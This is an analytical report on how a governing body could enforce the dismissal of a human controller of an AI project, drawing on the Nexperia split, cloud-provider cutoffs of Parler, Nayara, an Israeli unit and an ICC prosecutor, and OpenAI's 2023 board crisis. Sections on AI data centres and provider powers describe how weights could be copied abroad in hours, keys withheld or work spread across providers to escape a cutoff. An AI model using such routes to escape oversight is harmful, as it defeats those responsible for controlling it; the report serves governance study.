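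Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May 2026, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over the company. In August, Wingtech announced that the court had frozen Nexperia's stakes in the five Chinese subsidiaries, among other assets. In November, it reported that the court had also barred six parties from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia or disposing of certain intellectual property, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

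Nexperia filed that lawsuit against Wingtech, Zhang and two of its Chinese units. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reported that Nexperia accused them of building a separate supply chain that competed with the Dutch company. A Dutch court also granted an injunction to protect Nexperia's intellectual property in the European Union, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

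On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber prohibited Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, ordered it to withdraw claims from the Chinese court, and set penalties of up to €300 million for disobedience. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The penalties are still a real threat because Wingtech's stake in Nexperia is in the Netherlands. They give Wingtech a reason to cooperate, but they do not give Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen control of the Dongguan plant.

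The court-appointed managers have in effect proposed accepting the split. Under their plan, which Wingtech disclosed and refused, Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations and outside investors would take a majority stake in the rest of Nexperia.

### Mismanagement or expropriation

Karremans told parliament that Zhang had been improperly moving production equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled outside the Nexperia group. There were also plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved. He believed that without intervention, Europe would soon have lost Nexperia's wafer production, and with it the mutual dependence that gave each side a reason to keep supplying the other.

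In February the chamber found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It saw indications that Zhang, under the threat of sanctions, had changed strategy without consulting colleagues, and that the company had stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry. Nexperia had also restricted the powers of its European managers and announced their dismissal. These public findings are grounds for an inquiry, but they do not yet confirm the minister's account of a plan to remove production from Europe.

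Zhang denies the allegations. His lawyers told the court he was a businessman guiding Nexperia through geopolitical trouble, and Wingtech defended his strategy as suitable for a Chinese-owned company with large sales in the world's biggest car market. The Chinese side has also claimed €8 billion in damages from the Dutch state and accused it of political interference, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Wingtech calls the managers' restructuring plan an expropriation. The court rejects that word for its own measures because Yuching still owns the shares. But Yuching has lost most of what made them worth buying, since it can neither vote nor choose the management.

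American involvement is the most awkward part of the Dutch account. Jacobs reported that US officials had warned the Dutch that further escalation was likely unless Zhang left. Karremans insisted that he had acted without instructions from any country. He had decided on the order in principle on 25 September, four days before the American rule came out, though the company was already expecting sanctions by then.

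Wingtech also doubts that the court acted independently of the government. The ministry wrote to the court on 1 October and urged "rapid intervention" on 6 October, according to Caixin Global (2025). The court says the minister's order played no role in its February decision, and the legal tests are indeed different. But AMS Advocaten notes that the chamber had given the danger that the order and the American restrictions posed to the business as one reason for acting without a hearing. So the minister's order helped create the urgency, even if the judges reached their own view of Zhang.

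Beijing treated the dispute as a matter of supply-chain security. In February 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry called on the Dutch authorities to help find a lasting solution, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. Beijing's complaint about Dutch interference in a company is hard to reconcile with its own export ban, which disrupted the same supply chain far more abruptly.

### An AI company with data centres in several countries

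A similar split could occur in an AI company. A court where the company is headquartered might suspend the chief executive and take control of the owner's votes within a day, if local law allows it. That would help the council in the earlier example only if the director's project were a company subject to such a law and someone entitled to apply to the court were willing to do so. At Nexperia, the applicants were executives whose jobs were at risk.

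Data centres abroad would raise the same difficulty as the plant in Dongguan. Local technicians could keep obeying the old chief executive, and their government could protect them. That government could also bar the site from serving foreign customers, and the hospitals and firms that rely on the system would then press for a deal, as the carmakers did. Spreading data centres among several states would give more governments this power.

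Nexperia's European and Chinese plants performed different steps and needed each other, and the Chinese unit took most of a year to replace the European wafers. Two data centres with copies of the same weights, by contrast, can each run the whole system. A breakaway data centre would need power, maintenance and eventually new chips, but no further deliveries from headquarters to keep running its model. The successor would lose capacity and perhaps secrecy along with the foreign site, but she would still have a working copy, so the likely result is two rival controllers with the same model.

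Unlike Nexperia, an AI company's headquarters could cancel passwords or erase weights at a distant site over the network, if the successor gained control of the administrator accounts first. Staff at the site could prevent this by unplugging the connection in time.

Timing would matter even more with AI than it did in Nijmegen. Moving machines and production know-how takes months, so an order to freeze everything can still arrive before much has gone. Unlike a plant, model weights can be copied, and someone with access to them could send a copy abroad in hours or days.

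## When cloud providers cut off customers: Parler, Nayara Energy, an Israeli intelligence unit and the International Criminal Court

Since 2021, Amazon and Microsoft, which now rent compute to the largest AI developers, have cut off customers at short notice, including a social network, an oil refiner, an Israeli intelligence unit and, by some accounts, the prosecutor of an international court. None of these customers ran an advanced AI system, but the providers would have the same powers over the account of a dismissed controller. A provider can usually use these powers from its head office even when the machines are in another country, whereas Nexperia's managers in Nijmegen needed the cooperation of people in Dongguan.

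### What a provider can switch off and what it can see

A cloud provider owns the machines and runs the software that allocates them, so it can cut off a customer in several ways. Blocking logins locks out the customer's staff but may leave their programs running. Taking back the AI chips assigned to the customer stops any model running on them, but leaves the weights on the provider's disks. The provider can also block access to that storage or delete it. Customers usually encrypt what they store, and if the provider's own service holds the encryption keys, the provider can disable a key, which makes the files unreadable until someone enables it again.

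A body that wants a successor to take over would ask the provider to take back the chips and block outgoing traffic but leave the storage intact. Even this may fail if the customer keeps the encryption keys outside the provider's systems, as some do, because a dismissed director could then leave her successor with files that only she can open.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes four roles that cloud providers could play in regulating AI. As securers, they guard buildings, hardware and networks against thieves. As record keepers, they log who rented which machines and for how long. As verifiers, they check who customers are and whether customers' use of compute matches what they declared. As enforcers, they restrict or refuse compute.

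In a contested dismissal, the successor could learn from the provider's records what the director had been running and on how many chips. Verification could show whether she had obeyed an order to scale down. The provider's security role is less helpful to the council in the earlier example, because the provider's locks also keep the council out until the provider accepts that the director has lost her post.

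Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, and suggest that a provider could instead reduce the customer's compute or stop a single suspicious job. Cutting off one model while leaving the customer's other work running is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. The exception is when a provider sells access to a developer's model on its own platform, because it knows which model it is serving and can withdraw it.

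A provider can see the type and number of chips a customer uses, the hours of use, the power the chips draw and the traffic between them, all without looking at code or data. These can indicate whether the customer is training a large model or serving one to users. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but in such studies the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. A provider could therefore tell the council that the director is probably training something large, but not whether it is the system she has lost the right to run.

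### Parler: a day's notice, five weeks offline and a new chief executive

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. It said it was doing so because Parler had no effective way of removing posts that encouraged violence. No court or government had ordered the suspension.

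Parler sued on the morning after the site went down. It argued that AWS owed it 30 days to correct any breach, and one clause of the contract did say so. But the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) explains that the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend a customer as soon as it determined that the customer was in breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke the rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

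Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January to order AWS to restore service while the case continued. She thought Parler was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Parler had warned that it faced "extinction", but had conceded that damages could make up for much of the harm. The court ruled within ten days of the suit, which is quick for litigation, but Parler was offline throughout.

The terms that helped AWS would be less useful to the council. They allowed suspension because the customer had broken the provider's rules, and a director who refuses to leave her post does not obviously break rules about content or illegal use. If she pays her bills and runs the same model as before, the provider might have no ground for suspending her unless the contract lists her dismissal as one.

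On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones web page through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). The site returned with a smaller hosting company on 15 February, about five weeks after the cutoff. AWS had promised in its notice to preserve Parler's data so that Parler could move it. Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores, so Amazon was not the only cause of its trouble.

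By then Parler had lost its chief executive, John Matze. The board, which the investor Rebekah Mercer controlled, dismissed him on 29 January, while the site was still down. Matze said he had argued for firmer action against people who incite violence and had met with silence, while an ally of Mercer's blamed his management. AWS had not asked for Matze's departure and did not take Parler back after it. The outage may have contributed to his dismissal, but the owners already had the power to remove him and could appoint a successor without Amazon's help. Matze contested his treatment in court but did not hold on to the company's systems, so the owners did not need to have its computing cut off to enforce the dismissal.

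### Nayara Energy: European sanctions and an Indian court

Nayara Energy runs India's third-largest refinery, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Microsoft, an American company that supplied Nayara through an Indian subsidiary, then stopped Nayara's email and other services.

The length of the outage is unclear. Sources told Reuters that it began on a Tuesday, apparently 22 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. But The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates it to Monday 28 July. In a statement quoted by the data-centre news site Baxtel, Nayara complained that Microsoft had given no notice and offered no recourse. Nayara also said it had paid for its licences in full and could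 no longer reach its own data. It turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff, so that employees could write to each other, but Rediff could not recover their old messages.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services until arbitrators could hear the dispute (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). On 28 July the judge gave Microsoft two days to respond. Microsoft restored the services before the hearing on 30 July, and the judge closed the case that day without deciding who was right, leaving all the parties' rights and arguments open (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr*, Delhi High Court, 2025). A week later the court added that Nayara could take any remaining grievances to Microsoft, which would have to address them.

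Microsoft did not publicly explain why it changed its mind. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) quotes the company as saying it was in talks with the European Union about continuing the service. The approaching hearing probably mattered too, since an Indian judge can give orders to Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. Hydrocarbon Processing attributes Nayara's refinery cutbacks at the time to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the outage was not the main cause.

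A provider that does business in many countries can thus face conflicting orders. If the director's project bought its compute through a local subsidiary, a friendly government or court could order that subsidiary to reconnect her. Even if the council had already persuaded the parent company, the parent would have to choose between following the council's decision and keeping its business in that country.

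### The Israeli unit that moved its data first

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) cited the company's ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians and credited The Guardian's reporting. Microsoft employees and investors had also put pressure on the company.

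Microsoft relied on The Guardian's reporting because it had chosen not to look at what its customer stored. It reviewed its own accounts, documents and messages, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that the review ended without anyone examining the customer's data. It also cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. A provider's head office may know less about an important customer than its local staff do, and those staff may sympathise with the customer.

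Unit 8200 had about seven weeks between the article and the announcement, and it seems to have needed only days to move its data. Sources cited in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's report, said that a store of up to 8,000 terabytes of calls left the Netherlands in early August and that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025) notes in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli officials later told the press they had backed up the data before the cutoff and that the cutoff had not damaged the army's capabilities. Officials would have reason to say this even if it were untrue, but it fits the reported transfer.

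Model weights are much easier to move than the call archive. A model with four trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up eight terabytes, a thousandth of the archive's reported size. If a provider announces a review before it restricts outgoing traffic, a dismissed controller has more than enough time to copy the weights.

The Israeli ministry kept many other Microsoft services, including licences for Windows and Office. No outside body reviewed Microsoft's decision. Berger suggests that American lawmakers might consider giving the federal government a say in such cases, and warns that security agencies may avoid private providers, especially foreign ones, if cutoffs become common. By May 2026 Israel's defence units had shifted large parts of their cloud work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, according to the Globes report relayed by The Decoder.

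Amazon and Google had contracts with the Israeli government under a programme called Nimbus, for which they agreed to build data centres in Israel. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus terms forbid both companies from suspending the government's access, even if the government breaks their usual rules. Customers with enough bargaining power can therefore persuade a provider, before any dispute begins, to give up its right to cut them off.

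### One email account at the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

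Microsoft said it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two versions are compatible if only Khan lost his account. It is unclear from Microsoft's wording whether its own staff or the court's administrators disconnected him.

Khan could quickly get a new email address, but that would not restore his old mailbox. The US Treasury, which can take names off its sanctions list, and American courts could review the sanctions against him. The International Criminal Court had no say in them. In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. By then Microsoft had promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend cloud services in Europe, but that promise would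 not necessarily help an individual under sanctions.

Losing an email account did not remove Khan from office, which only the court's member states can do. But cutting off one person is closer to what the council wants than a general shutdown. An AI project's compute contract would normally be with the project, with the director only representing it. If a court or company register recognises her successor as entitled to act for the project, the provider can reset the administrator passwords for the successor. The director could then lose access while the machines kept running. This would effectively remove her, as long as the successor could decrypt the weights and the director had no usable copy elsewhere.

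But the provider must know whom to believe. If the council and the director each write to it claiming to speak for the project, it will probably want a court to decide, and may leave the existing passwords in place until then.

### Moving an AI developer is harder than moving a website

Parler took about five weeks to move its website, which could run on ordinary servers that many companies offer. A leading AI developer uses hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Heim and colleagues point out that training a large model requires the chips to be close together, at least with 2024 technology, so spare capacity scattered over many sites is a poor substitute. The work of serving a finished model to users is easier to split across sites.

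Cloud providers also use different chips. Amazon and Google design their own, and software tuned for those does not run well on Nvidia's without further work. A developer that has used only one kind would lose time adapting its software after a cutoff. Anthropic already runs its models on all three. If a provider cut off a developer during a training run, the developer could continue elsewhere from the last saved copy of the model, but only if it had stored that copy with another provider and could find enough chips.

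Finding the chips can be quick. In 2026 Anthropic waited about a month for Colossus 1, less time than Parler spent offline. But Colossus 1 was already running, and a dismissed controller could not count on finding another site like it.

Large developers also depend less on any one provider than they used to. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. That November, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon. A council trying to stop OpenAI or Anthropic completely would have to persuade several providers to act at about the same time. Otherwise, as Ansari warns, a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across others, including some in other jurisdictions.

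Providers that agree to refuse a customer may violate competition law. Parler accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter to drive it out of the market, but the judge rejected the claim at that stage because she saw no evidence that the two had acted together. A joint refusal by Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be evidence of acting together, though the customer would also have to prove that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade. A court order addressed to each provider would be legally safer for them than a private agreement.

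The terms are also likely to differ from Parler's, because a customer that spends billions can negotiate its own contract, with longer notice and fewer grounds for suspension. Ninety days' notice, as in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, would give a defiant controller plenty of time to arrange a move. A power to suspend service immediately for breach is much more useful as a backstop, but a developer that depends on the compute has good reason to resist it.

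### Providers with their own stake in the outcome

Cutting off a leading AI developer is expensive for its provider. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic, it would have to find new tenants for whole data centres. Amazon gave up far less when it dropped Parler. A provider that expects the controller to win may prefer to keep her as a customer, especially if she can move her work to its competitors.

Some providers also own part of the developers they supply. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. American and British competition authorities were already looking into such ties when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. A shareholder might support a dismissal it thinks is good for the company and resist one that threatens its investment, regardless of the governing rules. In November 2023, for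 example, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's dismissed chief executive and to any staff who followed him.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX also develop AI models, and could win customers if a rival they host went offline, so even a justified cutoff would look suspicious. Parler had little to support its claim that AWS was favouring Twitter, which had agreed in December 2020 to put its main service on AWS but had not yet moved. An AI developer cut off by Google could make a stronger claim of this kind, because Google competes with it directly. Google is also a shareholder in Anthropic, however, and would lose from an Anthropic outage in that role even though the outage might help its own models. Governments can add to the pressure, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it tried to use Anthropic's cloud providers against it.

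A contract could reduce the provider's discretion by requiring it to transfer the account when a named court or arbitrator confirms the controller's dismissal, and by compensating it for lost revenue. It could also require the provider to preserve the weights and restrict outgoing traffic while the case is pending. The project would have to agree these terms with every provider it uses before the controller had any reason to resist.

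## OpenAI in November 2023: a valid dismissal reversed with a compute supplier's help

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. The board was entitled to dismiss him, but Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, helped to reverse the decision by offering Altman and his staff jobs. Microsoft did not cut off anyone's computing power during those five days.

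Many of the details became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. It went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case before the trial, and warns that the latest batch was a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims. The witnesses were also describing events from two and a half years earlier, in which most of them had taken sides.

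### From dismissal to return

A nonprofit board governed OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary in which Microsoft and others had invested. Four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Altman and nobody voted against, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. They relied partly on a report by one of the four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In its milder public announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples.

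The board had told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, only the night before that she would become interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and resigned within hours. The head of research and several colleagues had also resigned by that night.

On Saturday morning Altman was already on a call with the board. That evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told him through Nadella that the company had a new subsidiary ready for him, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

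On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. On Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, at first without a board seat. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board.

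The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or any warning to important stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The directors who commissioned the review got their seats through the settlement with Altman, so its criticism of the old board deserves some caution. Its finding that the dismissal was valid is more credible, because those directors had little reason to want it.

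The dismissal also worked at first. Unlike the director in the earlier example, Altman did not keep the passwords or lock anyone out, and Murati and then Shear lawfully held his post. But the board did not find a successor who would defend its decision. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Murati used her two days in the post to work for Altman's return, and Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

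### What Microsoft supplied and what it offered

Since 2019, Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI. It had also built supercomputers for OpenAI and was its only cloud provider. In return, Microsoft had a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI.

The licence covered the models themselves. When the companies renegotiated in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that Microsoft "retains" rights to model weights and architecture and to the code for running and fine-tuning models. The wording suggests that Microsoft already had those rights in 2023, so Altman's team would probably not have had to start from scratch.

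Nadella made a similar point in public in 2023, saying "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything". Musk's lawyers quoted the remark at the trial, as NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* reported. Nadella also said that year that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his explanation that he had been talking about the technology, and that if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had a stake in it.

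Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft expected to spend about $25 billion on taking over the OpenAI team. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, gives a figure of up to $29 billion. The money would have matched the employees' pay and their unvested equity (shares that OpenAI had promised them but they did not yet own). Other companies were recruiting too, though the staff letter mentioned only Microsoft. The chief executive of Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, but he could not offer them the models they had been working on.

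Throughout the crisis, Microsoft promised to keep supplying OpenAI. On the Friday it said it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023), and on the Sunday Nadella repeated the commitment in the post announcing his plans for Altman. Forbes reported that weekend that some investors hoped Microsoft would withhold cloud credits to pressure the board, but Microsoft did not publicly threaten to do so.

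Microsoft might have struggled to keep both promises. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had already diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams. Hundreds of researchers arriving from OpenAI would have needed a great deal of compute, and some of it could well have come from machines that OpenAI was using or expecting to get. Helping Altman would then have partly cut off OpenAI's supply.

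### How much the offer of compute contributed

The staff were turning against the board before Microsoft offered them anything, so Microsoft did not create their loyalty to Altman. Some resigned on the Friday, and over the weekend Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues about a "whole horde" of employees who had promised Altman and Brockman that they would leave.

The offer made the board take the employees' threats to leave more seriously. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that it "changed the calculus for us". *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also quotes her as saying that Microsoft's involvement made the threat of a mass exit much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner has some interest in this explanation, because it makes the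 board's retreat look less like its own failure. But the order of events supports her. The board withstood two days of resignations and negotiations and appointed Shear on Sunday, then gave in within two days of Nadella's announcement.

Sutskever's testimony suggests that the staff did more than Microsoft to reverse the dismissal. He said he changed his mind because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return. Musk's complaint, as reproduced by HackerNoon, goes further than any of these witnesses, alleging that Microsoft and Altman used their positions to force most of the board out. Toner's account supports the claim that Microsoft's offer weakened the board, but does not show that Microsoft intended it to.

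Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the company fell apart, the sale would fail and their shares might become worthless. Because Microsoft had promised to match their equity, they could threaten to leave without giving up that money. No published evidence distinguishes those who signed the letter out of loyalty from those who signed to protect their shares, and many probably had both motives.

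The board made matters worse by refusing to explain itself. It had Sutskever's report, but Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. He could only guess at "jealousies", and called the board's handling "amateur city". Murati might have been a persuasive witness for the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, in a deposition shown at the trial, she swore that Altman had once falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. With such evidence, the board might have kept Shear on its side and persuaded Microsoft to stay neutral. It would have been less likely to win over most of the staff, who had worked with Altman for years and stood to lose a lot of money.

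The evidence therefore supports a fairly modest claim about compute. The revolt began out of loyalty to Altman and grew because the board stayed silent, and the share sale gave employees a further motive. Without a supplier behind Altman, the board could have hoped that many of those threatening to leave would stay, since a new company would have needed months or years to acquire comparable chips and develop comparable models. Microsoft's offer made that hope look unrealistic. But the offer also included jobs, money and access to the models, so the case does not show how many people would have been willing to leave for the compute alone.

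According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that the directors had also discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, head of both. This would have given them a successor with his own staff and cloud providers. But Microsoft could effectively veto a merger under the 2019 partnership terms, so the board would probably have needed its consent while it was preparing to hire Altman.

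### How a supplier can protect a dismissed controller

A supplier can thus defeat a removal without cutting off anyone's compute, by offering the dismissed controller another place to work. Microsoft never had to use whatever rights it had to suspend OpenAI's service. The board needed Microsoft to refuse to equip Altman elsewhere. A compute cutoff would not have helped the board, because Altman had already left and OpenAI's machines were running for the board's own appointee.

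Microsoft could have backed the board by promising its chips only to OpenAI's new leadership and declining to hire OpenAI's staff. Employees could still have joined Google or followed Altman into a start-up, but they would have had to leave the models behind. More of them would probably have waited to see what Shear did, and ChatGPT would have kept running on the same machines. Microsoft would have risked losing the best people to its competitors, which Nadella called "the worst outcome". An agreement with OpenAI not to hire its employees might have broken American competition law, so Microsoft would have been safer deciding on its own not to hire them.

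To stay neutral, Microsoft would have had to honour the supply contract and treat applicants from OpenAI like any others. Its statement on the Friday came close to this. Some researchers would have left, but there would have been no place ready for all of them, so the board could have waited to see how many carried out their threat to leave. Service to customers would have been safe for the first weeks and would then have depended on how many engineers stayed.

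By supporting Altman, Microsoft protected the employees' income and gave them a way to stay together. It also protected its own customers, because it had the right to keep selling OpenAI's models even if OpenAI failed. If most of its employees had left, OpenAI would have kept its name, its contracts and the model weights, but had hardly anyone to run them. Nadella told the court that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". If so, Microsoft's offer had the opposite effect, since the employees could use it to bargain with the board.

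Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. In a text conversation with Altman on the Tuesday, Nadella opposed two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, later testifying that he had objected to their ties to competitors, Google and Amazon. Scott also firmly opposed Greene, but he had suggested Gordon himself. Smith thought Summers "too risky", but Summers got a seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board the following March. GeekWire reports Nadella's testimony that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Nadella's advice. The board was formally free to do so, since the outgoing directors appointed the new ones, but Altman was negotiating his return at the time and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" his proposal. Microsoft then took a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave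 up in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

The council in the earlier example would therefore need a cloud provider to promise both to shut the director out of the project's account and not to supply her next project for some period after her dismissal. The council could not easily rely on non-compete agreements with the director and her staff instead, at least in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce them. A restriction on the provider's sales might be easier to enforce, but the provider would want something in return for turning away such a customer. The council would also have to limit the provider's licence to the models, so that the provider could not lawfully hand them to the director.

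### OpenAI's suppliers in 2026

Microsoft's exclusive position ended in January 2025, but the company kept the first option on new business from OpenAI. It gave up that option in the restructuring of October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. The restructuring left Microsoft with a slightly larger stake in the for-profit company than the nonprofit's 26%, although the nonprofit's board still controls the company. In April 2026 Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026), but Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud.

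OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026 that the company had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and now had several, which gave it "resilience". OpenAI has since signed more contracts. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that it agreed in November with TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, on 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, using chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

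Oracle and Microsoft still hold roughly three quarters of OpenAI's signed compute contracts by value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on an unofficial tracker, puts the total at $730 billion. Oracle's contract is worth about $300 billion. These are face values spread over years, and the cancellation terms of most of the contracts are not public.

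Oracle's role is larger than its share of the contracts suggests. OpenAI trained its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in Oracle's cloud at Abilene, Texas, and runs it there too, according to *Oracle-Aktie gibt nach*, an article on the German financial site finanzen.net. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) reported that Oracle told investors in November 2026 that it had enough money to fulfil the contract, that the Abilene campus was nearly finished and that its next site of that scale had its permits. An interruption at Abilene would hurt OpenAI badly. But Oracle depends on OpenAI for a large part of its future revenue, so it has a strong reason to keep the machines running for whoever is lawfully in charge and can pay.

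A board that dismissed OpenAI's chief executive today would thus find it easier to keep the company supplied with computing power. If one provider sided with the chief executive and neglected OpenAI, others could take over some of the work. But the board would find it harder to stop the chief executive from setting up elsewhere, because more companies now have the chips to host a breakaway team. It would have to win over all of them, whereas in 2023 it mainly needed Microsoft.

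Microsoft would still be the most dangerous of these companies to the board. Oracle or Amazon could offer a dismissed chief executive chips and salaries, but Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Under the earlier terms, the old board could have threatened to end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, though hardly anyone would have believed such a claim in 2023. An independent panel must now confirm any declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the models even if it does. Since the restructuring, Microsoft has also been free to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own, so it has more use for a team of experienced researchers.

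Hiring OpenAI's whole staff would probably now cost more than even Microsoft would pay. In 2023 Microsoft was ready to spend $25 billion, about 29% of OpenAI's planned valuation. The same fraction of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in 2026 would be nearly $250 billion, though the true figure is probably lower because new investors have diluted the employees' share. Hiring only the chief executive and a few dozen leading researchers would cost a supplier much less. OpenAI might survive their departure, and a board that had explained its decision and chosen a willing successor could perhaps accept it.

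## The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026: pressure on an AI developer through its cloud providers

In February 2026 the US government tried to decide for Anthropic's suppliers whether they would support the company, a kind of choice Microsoft had made for itself at OpenAI in November 2023. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no company doing business with the American military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which then supplied most of Anthropic's compute, were both military contractors. Anthropic would have lost that compute if the two companies had obeyed, but they kept supplying it. The government later conceded in court that this ban had no legal basis.

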